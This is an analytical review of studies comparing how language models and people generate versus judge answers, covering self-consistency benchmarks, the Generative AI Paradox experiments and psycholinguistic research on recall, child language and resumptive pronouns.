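Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Given a correct definition, Mancoridis and colleagues then tested three uses of the concept.

| Use of the concept | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples that people had supplied | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating an example under constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
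| Editing a text so that it becomes an example or stops being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported rates aren't all on the same scale. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for the yes-or-no classifications to correct for guessing, but they didn't adjust the other two rates because guessing wouldn't produce a valid haiku, for example. The conference version gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55 in both versions.

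The rescaling affects whether models appear to judge better than they generate. Judging looks easier on raw errors, with 28% wrong against 40% for generation, but harder after the correction for guessing. Neither comparison is very clean, because the generation task had extra demands, such as writing about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity", while the classification examples came from economics students, poetry competitions and a Reddit forum. For the Reddit posts, the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists on whether the writer showed, for example, the spotlight effect.

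*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Mancoridis and colleagues claim no human would give such combinations of right and wrong answers, but didn't test any humans. It adds that students often memorize a definition they can't apply, and argues that doubling the numbers makes them look worse than they are.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about memorizing. When they also required some correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding, its performance on further questions improved only modestly. The missing human baseline is still a serious gap, though the post includes a guess that people would fail less often than the models. The complaint about doubling is weaker, because doubling is a reasonable correction for guessing. In undoing it, the post also halves the generating and editing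 rates, which the paper had not doubled, so it gives 20% where the paper gives 40%.

### Ten models and twelve tests

The largest study of this kind so far is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models on 491 concepts, with 3,951 trials in total. The newest of the ten, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from late 2025, so the results don't cover any model released in 2026.

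Each test starts from a question in an existing test set. The model says which concept the question depends on, produces something that involves this concept, and later checks its own work. There are twelve such tests, in three families.

In two tests, the model alters a multiple-choice question. In the first, called "none of the above", it has to rewrite the question so that every original option is wrong, and add "none of the above" as the new right answer. Given "What is 3 + 5?" with options 8, 9, 10 and 11, it could change the sum to 3 + 15. It then has to answer its own question. A model may answer the original correctly, write the new version, and then fail to pick "none of the above". In the second test, the model has to change the question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct.

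Four tests concern an answer and its reasoning, and six concern examples and properties of the concept. In one of the six, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as its example and listed attributes such as being clearly marked and strategically important. When asked whether the example had all the attributes it had listed, the model answered no.

To compare tests with different formats, Mancoridis and Hitzig compute chance-corrected agreement:

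corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 1/5 for the "none of the above" test, 1/4 for the other multiple-choice test and 1/2 for the ten yes-or-no tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "none of the above" 77% of the time, which gives a score, corrected for chance, of (0.77 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.71. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, little better than guessing. These scores come from few trials and have standard errors of about 0.15.

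The averages over all ten models for the yes-or-no tests were as follows.

| What the model has to produce | What it should then confirm | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer with sound reasoning | Both are right | 0.66 |
| An example of the concept | It is valid | 0.89 |
| An example with attributes that all hold | They all hold | 0.78 |
| A list of examples | All are valid | 0.60 |
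| A list of the concept's properties | The concept reliably has them | 0.77 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | The reasoning is wrong | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Both are wrong | 0.79 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | The reasoning is incomplete | −0.08 |
| An invalid example | It is invalid | 0.67 |
| An example with an attribute that doesn't hold | Some attribute fails | 0.91 |

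Sampling noise doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 trials five times each, and on average 92% of the repeats gave the most common result for that trial.

Botched generation is harder to rule out. If a model rewrites a question badly, so that one of the old options is still correct, and then picks that option, the trial counts as a disagreement even though the model answered the question correctly. Mancoridis and Hitzig had GPT-5 Pro check whether 200 outputs complied with the instructions. It passed 82% of them, and when Mancoridis and Hitzig reviewed ten passes and ten failures, they judged all twenty compliant. But they had told GPT-5 Pro to check only the format and ignore whether the output achieved its purpose, so the check doesn't address this problem.

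The tests counted trials from multiple-choice sources only if the model had answered the original question correctly. They also excluded trials in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.2, for example, wouldn't give a deliberately wrong explanation to a 56-year-old who wanted to know how often to exercise. The average scores therefore cover only multiple-choice questions the model could answer and requests it accepted.

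### Endorsement bias in the twelve tests

A validator can appear to have endorsement bias here either because it approves of whatever it sees or because it says "yes" to any question. In the first five rows of the table above, both habits produce a "yes". In the last five, the question is whether something is wrong, so a validator that approves of everything answers "no", while one that says "yes" to any question still answers "yes".

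The tests guard against a validator that finds everything acceptable, since it would get the first five rows right and the last five wrong, for an average of zero after the chance correction. But a validator that always said "yes" would score a perfect 1 on all ten rows, because "yes" is the consistent reply in each. Even if it only guessed on the two multiple-choice tests, its average over the twelve would be 0.83. The chance correction doesn't fix this, because it assumes a validator that says "yes" half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating endorsement bias from real consistency needs more work.

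A tendency to say "yes" can't fully explain the scores. When the models had to confirm that their own reasoning was incomplete, they said "no" slightly more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed only 39% of its lists of attributes that should all hold, finding a fault in the other 61%, but it confirmed 100% of its lists that should contain a false attribute. It seems to be either a strict validator or a careless generator. Mancoridis and Hitzig score the two results separately, one as poor and the other as perfect. The formula from the 2023 benchmark combines them into (0.39 + 1 − 0)/2, or about 70%.

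Future versions could easily fix this by asking the model the same question, whether an example is valid, about both the examples that should be valid and those that should be invalid, as the 2025 study did.

### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

A company building a system in which a model reviews its own work would presumably prefer a consistent model. Mancoridis and Hitzig wanted to know whether consistent models are also more reliable. They used MedMistakes-Validated, a set of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it might be anxiety. The model says it probably is, and tells the patient to seek emergency care if certain warning signs appear. The clinicians thought the urgent safety advice should have come first.

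For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, such as triage or epilepsy, they calculated what share of the related mistakes the model reproduced. A mistake with three concept tags counts for a third under each. They had to drop Gemini 3 Pro Preview because its provider had discontinued access, which left 440 pairs of a model and a concept. They then fitted this equation:

expected share of mistakes reproduced = logit⁻¹(β₀ + β₁ × accuracy + β₂ × consistency)

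Here logit⁻¹ turns log-odds back into a probability, accuracy is the model's score on medical exam questions about the concept, and consistency is its corrected agreement averaged over the twelve tests. β₂ was 1.116, so the more consistent models reproduced more mistakes. It would have been negative if consistency made models safer. The typical spread in consistency between pairs was 0.21. For a pair that reproduces 30% of its mistakes, an increase in consistency of 0.21 would correspond to reproducing about 35%.

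Our confidence in this result depends on which observations we treat as independent. If only results about the same concept are correlated, the standard error is 0.224 and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But results from the same model are also correlated, and there are only about nine models. Two-way clustering accounts for both correlations, which raises the standard error to 0.533 and gives p = 0.036. These standard errors tend to be too small with so few groups, so the p-value should probably be higher.

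The association also appears only between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline, so that concepts were compared only within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 with p = 0.66. Knowing that a model is more consistent about epilepsy than about asthma doesn't help predict which of the two it will handle worse. This undermines the most natural explanation of the finding, that a model holds a firm but mistaken idea of a concept, applies it both when answering and when checking, and so never catches the error. If that were happening, we would expect to see the association across concepts within a single model.

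The within-model result is weak evidence because the consistency scores for single concepts are noisy. They vary about as much as they would if each model had taken each test only once per concept. If the twelve results were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the observed figure is 0.21. Noise like this biases a coefficient towards zero. The 95% interval, roughly −0.5 to 0.8, excludes an effect as large as 1.116 but includes moderate ones.

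The remaining evidence is a correlation across nine models, and almost any trait that differs between them could produce it. One such trait is the length of their answers. If a model accepts each attribute on its own list 97% of the time, independently, it will accept a whole list of three 91% of the time and a list of ten only 74% of the time. Models that give shorter lists would therefore look more consistent, and they might also leave out more safety warnings. Another is how readily a model says "yes". Nobody has tested either explanation. Mancoridis and Hitzig stress that the study is observational. It also covers a selected set of known mistakes, so it doesn't estimate how often the models make mistakes in general.

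The result also depends heavily on the test about incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and p rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that many of the clinical mistakes were omissions, much like an explanation with a step missing. But a model scores well on this test by recognizing that its explanation is incomplete, and the models that scored higher reproduced more mistakes. If failing to notice omissions were the cause, they should have reproduced fewer. A model that answers "yes" too readily would also score well on this test, even if it couldn't recognize a missing step.

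### What a disagreement implies

When a question has a definite right answer and a model disagrees with its own answer, at least one of the answer and the grade must be wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues automated a test of this in 2025. They gave a model a question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. If it answered correctly, they had it write five more questions on the same concept, answer them and grade its answers. They also had it insert a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version, to detect a model that approves everything. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases. They double this to 0.62 and call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where the answer and the grade are both wrong. That argument supports 31% as the lower bound, since the doubled figure isn't a share of any set of cases.

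A model can reject its own answer and still have coherent beliefs. Suppose someone asks the consistent agent that Rodriguez and colleagues describe for a birthday it doesn't know, and makes it give a date. It picks one of 365 days, so when asked whether that date is right, it should say no. Its beliefs are consistent, but any of the tests above would count this as a failure. A model that guessed a date and then called it correct would pass. A faultless model should therefore score 100% only on questions where it is sure of the answer, and overconfidence is another trait that could make a model both consistent and error-prone.

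Agreement between a model's answers and its judgments can still indicate which of its answers are more likely to be correct. On trivia questions, Li and colleagues found that Alpaca-30B's answers matched the reference answer about ten percentage points more often when the model's own judgment agreed with them than when it didn't. A user may therefore have some reason to trust the answers a model confirms over those it rejects, but a higher consistency score is no reason to trust one model over another.

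## Experiments comparing generation and selection in models and people

People also make mistakes when they check their own work, so a model's mistakes are only surprising if people of similar ability would do better. West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tried to make that comparison. They propose that generative models learn to produce good work more readily than they learn to understand it, whereas people usually find producing it harder. By understanding they mean how well someone selects right answers or answers questions about a text. Their formal hypothesis for a task t is

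if g(human, t) = g(m_g, t), then u(human, t) − u(m_u, t) > ε

Here g is the generation score, u is the understanding score, m_g is the model that generates, m_u is the model that takes the understanding test, and ε is a margin described only as "reasonably large". In other words, a person who generates as well as the model should score clearly higher than the model on understanding.

The hypothesis compares models with people, so a model can judge better than it generates and still fit it. Suppose a model and a group of people both write acceptable answers to 70% of questions, but the model picks the right answer from a list 85% of the time and the people do so 97% of the time. Alpaca-30B's result on plan arithmetic, where it judged far better than it generated, is therefore not a counterexample. West and colleagues report a similar case, in which GPT-4 was often better at telling whether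 its output met an exact constraint, such as writing a sentence of exactly 82 characters, than at meeting it. They add that such checks are trivial for people.

This resolves most of the apparent conflict with studies that find models judge better than they generate. But it also makes the hypothesis a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", and the evidence for it depends on how accurately people's abilities were measured.

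### Thirteen language datasets

In the selective test, a model first answers a question freely and then, in a separate prompt, picks an answer from a list. West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between July and September 2023 on 13 datasets covering common sense, logical inference, dialogue, summaries and reading comprehension. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at generating but worse at selecting. Both models showed this pattern on seven of those ten, so it appeared in 17 of the 26 model-dataset pairs.

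Most of the datasets came with wrong options. For XSUM, a set of news summaries, and FaithDial, a set of dialogues based on given facts, West and colleagues had to make their own. An easy wrong option was the right response to a different text. To make a hard one, they swapped up to two names or similar details in the source text for others from the same document, and had GPT-4 write a response to the altered version. GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were easy and 19% when they were hard, while people's accuracy was consistently high.

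Each question had one right option and three wrong ones, so guessing would give 25%. If the test used the usual 500 examples, 19% is about three standard errors below that, so GPT-4 systematically favoured the wrong summaries. Style may be the reason, since GPT-4 had written all the wrong options and a person had written the right one. Crowd workers in the same study often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones because they were longer, more elegant or more informative. Style is probably not the whole explanation, because the hard options for FaithDial were produced the same way and accuracy fell less there. West and colleagues noticed that the models made most of their mistakes on long, difficult responses.

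### Rated answers and scored choices

The selective test scored generation and selection by different standards. A generated answer counted as right if at least two of three crowd workers judged it acceptable, but a selected answer counted as right only if it was the dataset's reference answer. An open question has many acceptable answers, so a model could score higher at generating than at selecting even if it understood the task just as well when selecting.

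In one of the paper's examples, Austin had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink. When asked why, GPT-4 wrote that he probably wanted to relax. When given the options "Settle down", "Go to the bar" and "Order a drink", it picked "Go to the bar", but the reference answer was "Settle down". I think GPT-4 was wrong, since "Go to the bar" doesn't explain why he went there. But "Settle down" is awkwardly worded, and a crowd worker who rated answers one at a time might have rejected it.

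The human scores have a more serious problem because nobody wrote answers for this comparison. The "human generation" score is the rating that workers gave the datasets' existing reference answers, which also served as the answer key for selection. If workers reject a tenth of those references, the human generation score is 90%, and the answer key is doubtful for the same tenth of the selection questions. Many references are also short phrases intended as multiple-choice options, so it's not surprising that GPT-4's full sentences scored higher. Different people wrote the references and took the selection test, so the study doesn't measure how well the same person generates and selects.

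The human selection scores are also majority votes of three workers, drawn from the 130 who did best in a qualification round. The models answered with random sampling at temperature 1, and West and colleagues don't mention any voting for them. If each worker is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Voting could therefore account for a lead of several points, but not for the 19% on XSUM.

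The comparison would be fairer if workers rated the options a model selects in the same way as the answers it writes, and if the same people wrote answers and took the selection test.

West and colleagues also claim that selecting is more tightly linked to generating in people than in GPT-4. They plot the selection and generation scores for each dataset and find a steeper line for people. But a steeper line doesn't necessarily mean a stronger correlation. Also, GPT-4's points for XSUM and FaithDial come from the hard options.

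### Questions about a model's own text

In the interrogative test, the model writes a text and then answers questions about it. For XSUM, it writes an article to fit a given summary, then sees several summaries and picks the one that best fits its article. West and colleagues used only texts that workers had approved. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often made errors, and people did better on the same questions.

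This comparison is cleaner because people and models read the same text and answered the same questions. But the hypothesis concerns people's answers about their own writing. West and colleagues didn't measure these answers and assumed they would be almost perfect. That may be right for simple questions, but it can be tested, and psychologists have studied how well people judge their own work.

The examples in the paper are weaker evidence than the scores. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" before Bob, an architect, sketches the house they build. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, it answered that the story mentions one sketch. West and colleagues call this an error because Bob sketched many designs over the years, but in the story the whole group sketched those designs, so GPT-4's answer is defensible. They also looked for simple questions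 that the model got wrong, so these examples don't show how often it fails.

### Different models for making and judging images

For images, West and colleagues used Midjourney as the generator and other models as the judges. The formula in the first version of the paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), refers to a single "model". The published version uses m_g and m_u, which it notes may be different models. This change makes the formula fit the experiment, but pairing a strong image generator with a weaker image judge from another developer can't show that a model's judgments disagree with its own output.

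One of the judges was CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. It had to choose between a successful Midjourney image and a wrong one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Easy wrong images came from a different caption, and hard ones were failed attempts at the same caption. The results below are for the version of CLIP that West and colleagues treat as the best, on four sets of captions.

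| | COCO | PaintSkill | T2ICompBench | DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney produces a matching image | 85% | 80% | 71% | 63% |
| CLIP selects the match, easy wrong image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP selects the match, hard wrong image | 71% | 64% | 69% | 57% |
| People select the match, hard wrong image | 86% | 99% | 94% | 100% |

The main results average the easy and hard pairs, which puts CLIP ahead of Midjourney on all four sets. On the hard pairs alone, CLIP falls behind on all four. Whether judging or generating appears ahead therefore depends on which wrong images the researchers choose, but people's lead over CLIP on hard pairs doesn't have this problem.

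West and colleagues also scored Midjourney generously. It makes four images for each caption, and they counted a success if any of them matched, since a user would pick the best. If each image had an independent 38% chance of matching, at least one would match 85% of the time. People did the picking, so the generation score includes some human selection. West and colleagues didn't ask people to draw anything, and assumed people would do worse than Midjourney.

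Newer "unified" systems both make and interpret images, so researchers no longer have to pair separate models. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested nine such systems with questions they could answer in either text or images, and found a persistent gap between the two kinds of answer. But these systems may not be fully unified, since many of them use separate components to encode images for understanding and for generation (*What Generation Knows*, 2026).

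A gap between understanding and generation in a unified multimodal model can have several causes. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes a model that lacks a fact, one that can't reason from it, and one whose understanding component has the fact but whose generating component can't use it. The researchers test for the third cause by adding new knowledge to the understanding component and checking whether it appears in the images. If it didn't, the model would have the opposite problem from one that creates what it doesn't understand.

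The mismatch between rating and scoring also appears in later work. *GuessBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 80% of 100 requests to make a picture of a Minecraft build, but on only 40% of the corresponding requests to identify one. A picture counted as correct if it contained the requested things and looked plausibly built. To identify a build, the model had to work out what another builder had in mind, which is a different and probably harder problem.

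### Grading answers to questions the model can answer

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of multiple acceptable answers by using 905 trivia questions with definite answers. In December 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered the questions and then graded the answers of other models, including Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model. Its three authors decided which answers were right.

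The most useful results are for questions that the grader had answered correctly, because a grader that used its own answer should have made almost no mistakes on them. The last four columns cover only these questions, and I calculated their values from the published counts.

| Grader | Its own answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All verdicts that were right | Score for always replying "correct" |
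|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 86% | 32% | 77% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 79% | 80% | 79% | 74% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 91% | 16% | 78% | 84% |

Oh and colleagues give the accuracy as 80–90%, but their counts yield 77–79%. (PaLM-2's counts also total more verdicts than three sets of answers would allow, so they may include verdicts on its own answers.) GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 would have scored higher by always replying "correct". Both could answer the questions but still accepted most of the wrong answers, which looks like endorsement bias. GPT-4 didn't have this bias, but it rejected about a fifth of the right answers.

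When the graders had answered a question incorrectly themselves, they still accepted 73% to 89% of other models' correct answers. A model might well recognize an answer it couldn't recall, although Oh and colleagues call this result paradoxical. PaLM-2's 89% is poor evidence of recognition, because the model also accepted 84% of wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4's 78% is more promising, but it is based on only 45 answers.

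Oh and colleagues did not test people as graders, so despite its title, their study can't confirm or refute the hypothesis of West and colleagues. It does show that a model can fail to apply an answer it can produce, at least when it has to reply with only a verdict.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 21 kinds of task. The models reasoned step by step both when answering and when judging answers from weaker models. They still judged right answers much more accurately than wrong ones, even on questions they had solved. On average, the share of answers each model labelled "correct" was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

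Lin and colleagues also measured the correlation between a model answering a question correctly and its judging someone else's answer to that question correctly, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. They conclude that judging is largely independent of generating, which I think is too strong. A judge that could solve half the questions, made no mistakes when judging answers to those, and guessed at random on the rest would show a correlation of only about 0.58, even though all its skill at judging would come from its skill at answering.

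When Lin and colleagues showed each judge its own earlier answer, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. This suggests the judges hadn't been fully using their ability to produce answers. But part of the rise is automatic, because a judge that compares everything with its own wrong answer will reject correct answers. On one set of exam questions, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half the questions correctly.

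### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison, with people and models both generating and selecting, on models from 2025 or 2026. Studies of newer models mostly compare models with one another. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 on mathematics problems, 0.71 on exam questions and 0.90 on programming. This is consistent with the weak correlations that Lin and colleagues found within single models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) points out that better judges can also be better generators even if each model's two abilities don't match.

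The hypothesis depends on people being better than models at selection, which may not last. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models and people saw portraits from the same pool of real photographs and AI-made counterparts, and the best models told the two apart more accurately than the people did. This is one narrow task, and the study didn't measure how well models or people could make portraits. West and colleagues expected the paradox to be more pronounced in weaker models, having often found it more pronounced in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4. If they were right, their 2023 figures probably overstate how far current models fall short of people.

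## Studies of the same asymmetry in people

West and colleagues assumed that people would answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly. For decades, psychologists and linguists have compared what people produce with what they recognize, understand or accept, and have found gaps in both directions.

### Words that people recall but don't recognize

Recognition is usually easier than recall. A popular theory in the 1960s explained this by splitting recall into two steps, in which the mind generates candidate words and then recognizes the right one. Recognition needs only the second step, so the theory predicts that people can always recognize a word they can recall. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that a language model must implicitly judge candidates to produce a valid answer.

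Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson challenged the theory in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973). Their participants studied pairs such as "train – BLACK", in which the first word was only weakly related to the one they had to remember. Tulving and Thomson then gave them strongly related words, such as "white", and asked them to write down whatever came to mind. People often wrote "black". But when asked to circle the studied words among those they had written, they recognized only about 24% of them. When given the weak cues again, they recalled about 63% of the studied words.

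The cues explain the difference. An open textbook hosted by the University of Prince Edward Island illustrates the principle, called encoding specificity, with a song that someone heard at a terrific party. People store an experience together with its setting, so the song can later bring back an evening that seemed forgotten. Similarly, a person who studies "train – BLACK" may store black as the color of a locomotive. The word "white" brings up black as its opposite, which doesn't match what the person stored, but "train" does.

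The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because the recognition figure covers only the studied words that people happened to write and depends on how sure they wanted to be before circling a word. Later experimenters also found the effect in tests of general knowledge. For example, a person may fail to pick out "Doyle" as a famous surname but still supply it when asked who wrote the Sherlock Holmes stories.

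This gap favours the generator, but it arises because the recognition test removes a cue that the recall test provides. In most tests of language models, the validator is given the question as well as the answer, so it has all the information the generator had and more. Encoding specificity therefore doesn't obviously explain why ChatGPT called 7+8=15 false, since the prompt included the whole sum.

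### Children's speech and understanding

In 1960 Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When an adult copied him and asked if it was his "fis", he said no, and kept insisting that it was his "fis". He was satisfied only when the adult said "fish".

The child could apparently hear a distinction that he couldn't pronounce, so his judgment was ahead of his speech. But this is an anecdote about one child, and phoneticians who measured other children's speech have found small differences between sounds that adults hear as identical. If this child's "fis" differed slightly from the adult's imitation, he was right to reject the imitation, and the gap between his judgment and his speech may have seemed larger than it was because the adult didn't hear the difference.

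With pronouns, the gap can go the other way. Many studies have found that children as old as six often accept "Mama Bear is washing her" as a description of Mama Bear washing herself. Yet when children speak, they mostly use "her" and "herself" correctly from a much younger age. In *When Production Precedes Comprehension* (2006), Petra Hendriks and Jennifer Spenader explain this without giving children one grammar for speaking and another for listening. They use two rules, the first of which overrides the second:

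1. A reflexive such as "herself" must refer to the subject of its own clause.
2. Speakers should prefer a reflexive to an ordinary pronoun.

These rules are enough for a child to choose the right pronoun when speaking. A child who means that Mama Bear washed herself says "herself", because the first rule allows it and the second makes it the preferred choice. If Mama Bear washed someone else, the first rule excludes "herself" and the child says "her". A listener who hears "herself" also has only one possible interpretation.

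But the rules don't help a listener who hears "her". The first rule applies only to reflexives, and the second concerns a choice of words that the speaker has already made. An adult rules out Mama Bear by reasoning that a speaker who meant her would have said "herself". Hendriks and Spenader propose that young children can't yet reason about the speaker's choice while listening, so they guess.

On this account, children use the same knowledge to produce and judge sentences, but it is sufficient only for producing them. A gap between producing and judging is therefore weak evidence that the two rely on separate knowledge. Researchers dispute the size of this gap in children, however. Conroy, Takahashi and colleagues (2009) argue in *Equal Treatment for All Antecedents* that many earlier tests made the wrong interpretation too tempting, and they found far fewer errors with more balanced stories.

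### Sentences that speakers use and then mark down

Adults also produce sentences that they don't accept. *Shared syntax between comprehension and production*, by Morgan, von der Malsburg and colleagues, gives the example "I just read a word that I don't know what it means." The "it" is a resumptive pronoun, which fills a position that English normally leaves empty, like the gap after "kidnapped" in "the girl that the fairies kidnapped". Some structures, called islands, sound bad with a gap inside them, and speakers often fill the gap with a pronoun. English speakers rate the resulting sentences as poor, although Irish and Hebrew routinely allow resumptive pronouns.

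Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets ran the best-known experiment on this in 2005, prompting people to say things like "This is a donkey that I don't know where it lives." Dillon and Momma (2022), in a set of course slides called *Grammar, comprehension & production*, give figures that appear to come from it. About 67% of utterances had the intended structure, and 56% did when speakers had a deadline. On a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (awful), such sentences scored 3.0 in writing and 3.3 in speech. Ordinary sentences apparently scored 1.7 and 1.9. People therefore rated the donkey-type sentences clearly worse than ordinary ones, but only around the middle of the scale.

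It is somewhat uncertain whether the same people produced and rejected these sentences. Heestand, Xiang and Polinsky (2011), in *Resumption Still Does Not Rescue Islands*, report that Ferreira and Swets had participants judge the structure they had just produced, and that Zukowski and Larsen had done the same in 2004. But Morgan and colleagues cite only Zukowski and Larsen for this point.

Speakers seem to plan these sentences, rather than starting carelessly, getting stuck and using the pronoun to escape. If they were getting stuck, a deadline should have made them use the structure more often, and it did not. Ferreira and Swets also found that people took longer to begin sentences containing resumptive pronouns than to begin acceptable alternatives, as they would if they were planning ahead. Hurried readers do not become more tolerant of the structure either. When Heestand and colleagues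 showed 24 people sentences one word at a time, at 400 milliseconds per word, a resumptive pronoun inside a relative clause scored no better than an illicit gap.

Morgan and Wagers (2018) studied this pattern in more detail in *English Resumptive Pronouns Are More Common Where Gaps Are Less Acceptable*. They gave 47 students a plain sentence and the beginning of a new one, and asked them to finish the new one without losing any of the meaning. Another 63 people rated possible completions from 1 to 7. The students used a resumptive pronoun instead of a gap in only 5% of usable answers with simple embedded clauses, but in 92% of those with adjunct clauses, such as "if a prince slayed the troll". Sentences with resumptive pronouns got low ratings in every type of clause.

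Morgan and Wagers could predict how often writers would produce a sentence with a resumptive pronoun from how bad the same sentence sounded with a gap instead of the pronoun (the adjusted R², the share of variation explained after a penalty for complexity, was 0.70), but not from how acceptable people found it with the pronoun (adjusted R² of −0.03). A rating measures how good a sentence is, but a speaker has to choose among the sentences that come to mind, and can choose a poor one if the others are worse. A language model makes a similar choice among possible answers when it generates.

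If this is right, the disagreement should shrink when people judge sentences by comparing them. Ackerman, Frazier and Yoshida (2018) argue in *Resumptive Pronouns Can Ameliorate Illicit Island Extractions* that it does. They say that raters can't detect the benefit of a resumptive pronoun unless they can compare it with the alternative, and that this difference in method produces the apparent split between production and comprehension. A sentence with a resumptive pronoun can still be bad even if people prefer it to one with a gap. In four experiments with between 96 and 300 participants each, Morgan and colleagues found that resumptive pronouns made readers and listeners less likely to interpret sentences correctly, so the low ratings seem to be justified.

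### How speakers check their own speech

Ferreira and Swets concluded that people don't use exactly the same grammatical rules to produce sentences as they do to understand them. Morgan and Wagers prefer an explanation in which speakers have one grammar and check their speech while planning it. They take the idea of this check from the psychologist Willem Levelt, who set out the standard account in *Speaking* (1989).

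In Levelt's account, a speaker decides what to say, finds the words and grammar for it, and then says it aloud. She checks her speech with the same comprehension system she uses to understand other people. She can check it as an inner plan, before she makes a sound, and again when she hears herself. If she notices a problem, she stops to repair it.

Levelt found evidence for the inner check in 1983, when he studied people describing patterns of coloured dots. One speaker said the "v" of what was presumably "vertical", then switched to "a horizontal line". He stopped too soon to have heard the mistake and reacted to it, so he must have caught it in the plan. But the check often fails, since Levelt's speakers repaired fewer than half of the wrong colour names they said.

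Morgan and Wagers propose that this check also produces resumptive pronouns. A speaker assesses the structure she has planned before she reaches the gap. The worse it seems, the more likely she is to abandon it and put an ordinary pronoun where the gap would have been. Her judgment steers her away from one bad sentence but doesn't guarantee that the replacement is good. This remains a hypothesis, because Morgan and Wagers inferred it from data on two different groups of people and didn't observe the check itself.

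### Arguments that people reject when they seem to be someone else's

The studies so far concern memory and grammar. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) is closer to the tests researchers give language models, because its participants judged their own reasoning without knowing it was theirs.

The researchers recruited 237 people online and gave each of them five short logic problems. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote an argument for it. They then saw the problems again and could change their answers. On four of the problems, they saw their earlier answer beside a different one, with an argument that the researchers had written but presented as another participant's. On the remaining problem, the researchers falsely told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument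 as someone else's. Participants who had been wrong were told they had chosen the valid answer, and those who had been right were told they had chosen the most common wrong one.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added a round in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer before writing any argument. The results below are for people who said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the switch. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

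| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who didn't notice | 108 | 86 |
| Had chosen the valid answer | 41% | 43% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| … when it supported the valid answer | 41% | 43% |
| … when it supported an invalid answer | 66% | 69% |
| Ended with the valid answer | 63% | 64% |

The rates of 56% and 58% of people rejecting their own arguments attract the most attention, but they are only slightly above the 50% that coin tosses would produce, since these people ended up choosing between two answers. The more important result is that they rejected bad arguments much more often than good ones, although they had shown no such discrimination while writing them. In the second experiment, participants who had to justify their quick answers changed 13% of the valid ones and 17% of the invalid ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

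Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are lazy critics of their own arguments and better critics of other people's. They suggest this is a reasonable division of labour in conversation, since a speaker can start with a weak argument and improve it if someone objects. They also connect this asymmetry to belief bias, people's tendency to examine an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. Trust in the source seems to matter less. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people's evaluations of equally strong arguments didn't seem to depend on whether they trusted the source.

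But the false reminder changed more than the apparent author. Participants who had answered wrongly now had the valid answer on the screen, labelled as their own, and some may have recognized it as better without finding any fault in the argument they had written. Participants also picked from five answers at first and effectively from two at the end, so guessing would have scored 20% and then 50%. Corrected for chance, accuracy was 0.26 in both rounds of the first experiment and went from 0.29 to 0.28 in the second. This correction is crude, because people who get a logic problem wrong usually fall for one tempting answer rather than guessing evenly. But it means that the rise of about 20 percentage points can't be taken as a measure of how much better people judge than they reason.

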